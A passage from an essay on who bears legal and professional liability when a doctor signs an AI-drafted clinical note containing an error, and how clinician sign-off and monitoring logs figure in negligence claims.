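*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* notes that legal liability depends on the country, how regulators classify the tool, the contracts and who contributed to the harm. It distinguishes this from professional accountability, so a doctor might face a complaint to her regulator even if the hospital pays the compensation.

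If a doctor signs a note with a wrong dose and the patient is harmed, a patient in the US or the UK would usually have to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and caused the harm. Missing an error is not automatically negligent. The doctor's lawyer might cite the message experiment, in which most physicians missed the error in each faulty draft. The patient's lawyer could answer that checking a dose against the recording takes ten seconds, and that a common mistake can still be careless.

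Her employer is generally liable for her negligence at work, although many US doctors are not hospital employees. The hospital may itself be at fault, for instance if it chose a tool without testing it or left her no time to read. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* sensibly suggests that developers answer for the tool's stated use, known limits and updates; hospitals for local testing, training and monitoring; and clinicians for interpreting the output for their patient. Abulibdeh and colleagues would go further and move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

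A claim against the developer is often harder, because the developer can argue that the doctor should have caught the error. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. This should make it easier for patients to claim for a defective tool without proving that anyone was careless.

For now, insurers and defence organisations tend to reinforce the doctor's role. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, has a framework that emphasises sign-off by a human clinician, according to a column in Medical Brief. But *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* notes that a signature documents a checkpoint and does not show that the review was effective.

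Clinician sign-off is meant to protect patients, but it may also weaken their claim to an explanation. European data protection law gives people rights over decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, observes that most clinical AI falls outside this rule because a clinician formally makes the decision.

#### Monitoring data in court

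Monitoring data could help either side. The doctor would find it hard to explain a log showing that she signed a two-page note after four seconds, but a log showing that she replayed the part of the recording about her patient's medicines would support her, even if she misheard it. The recording may also settle what the patient said.

Clinic-wide data mostly bears on whether the hospital took reasonable care. A low detection rate would count against the hospital if it ignored the result, but could be evidence of reasonable care if it added review time and measured again. The hospital should therefore record what it decided after each result and why, including any decision to do nothing.

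Some of this material may be confidential, because US federal law protects certain information that hospitals collect for patient safety organisations, and many states protect peer review. These protections vary and usually do not cover the patient's record or the computer logs behind it. Once a patient makes a claim, the hospital should suspend its normal deletion schedule, because deleting a log after that could damage its case more than anything the log contains.
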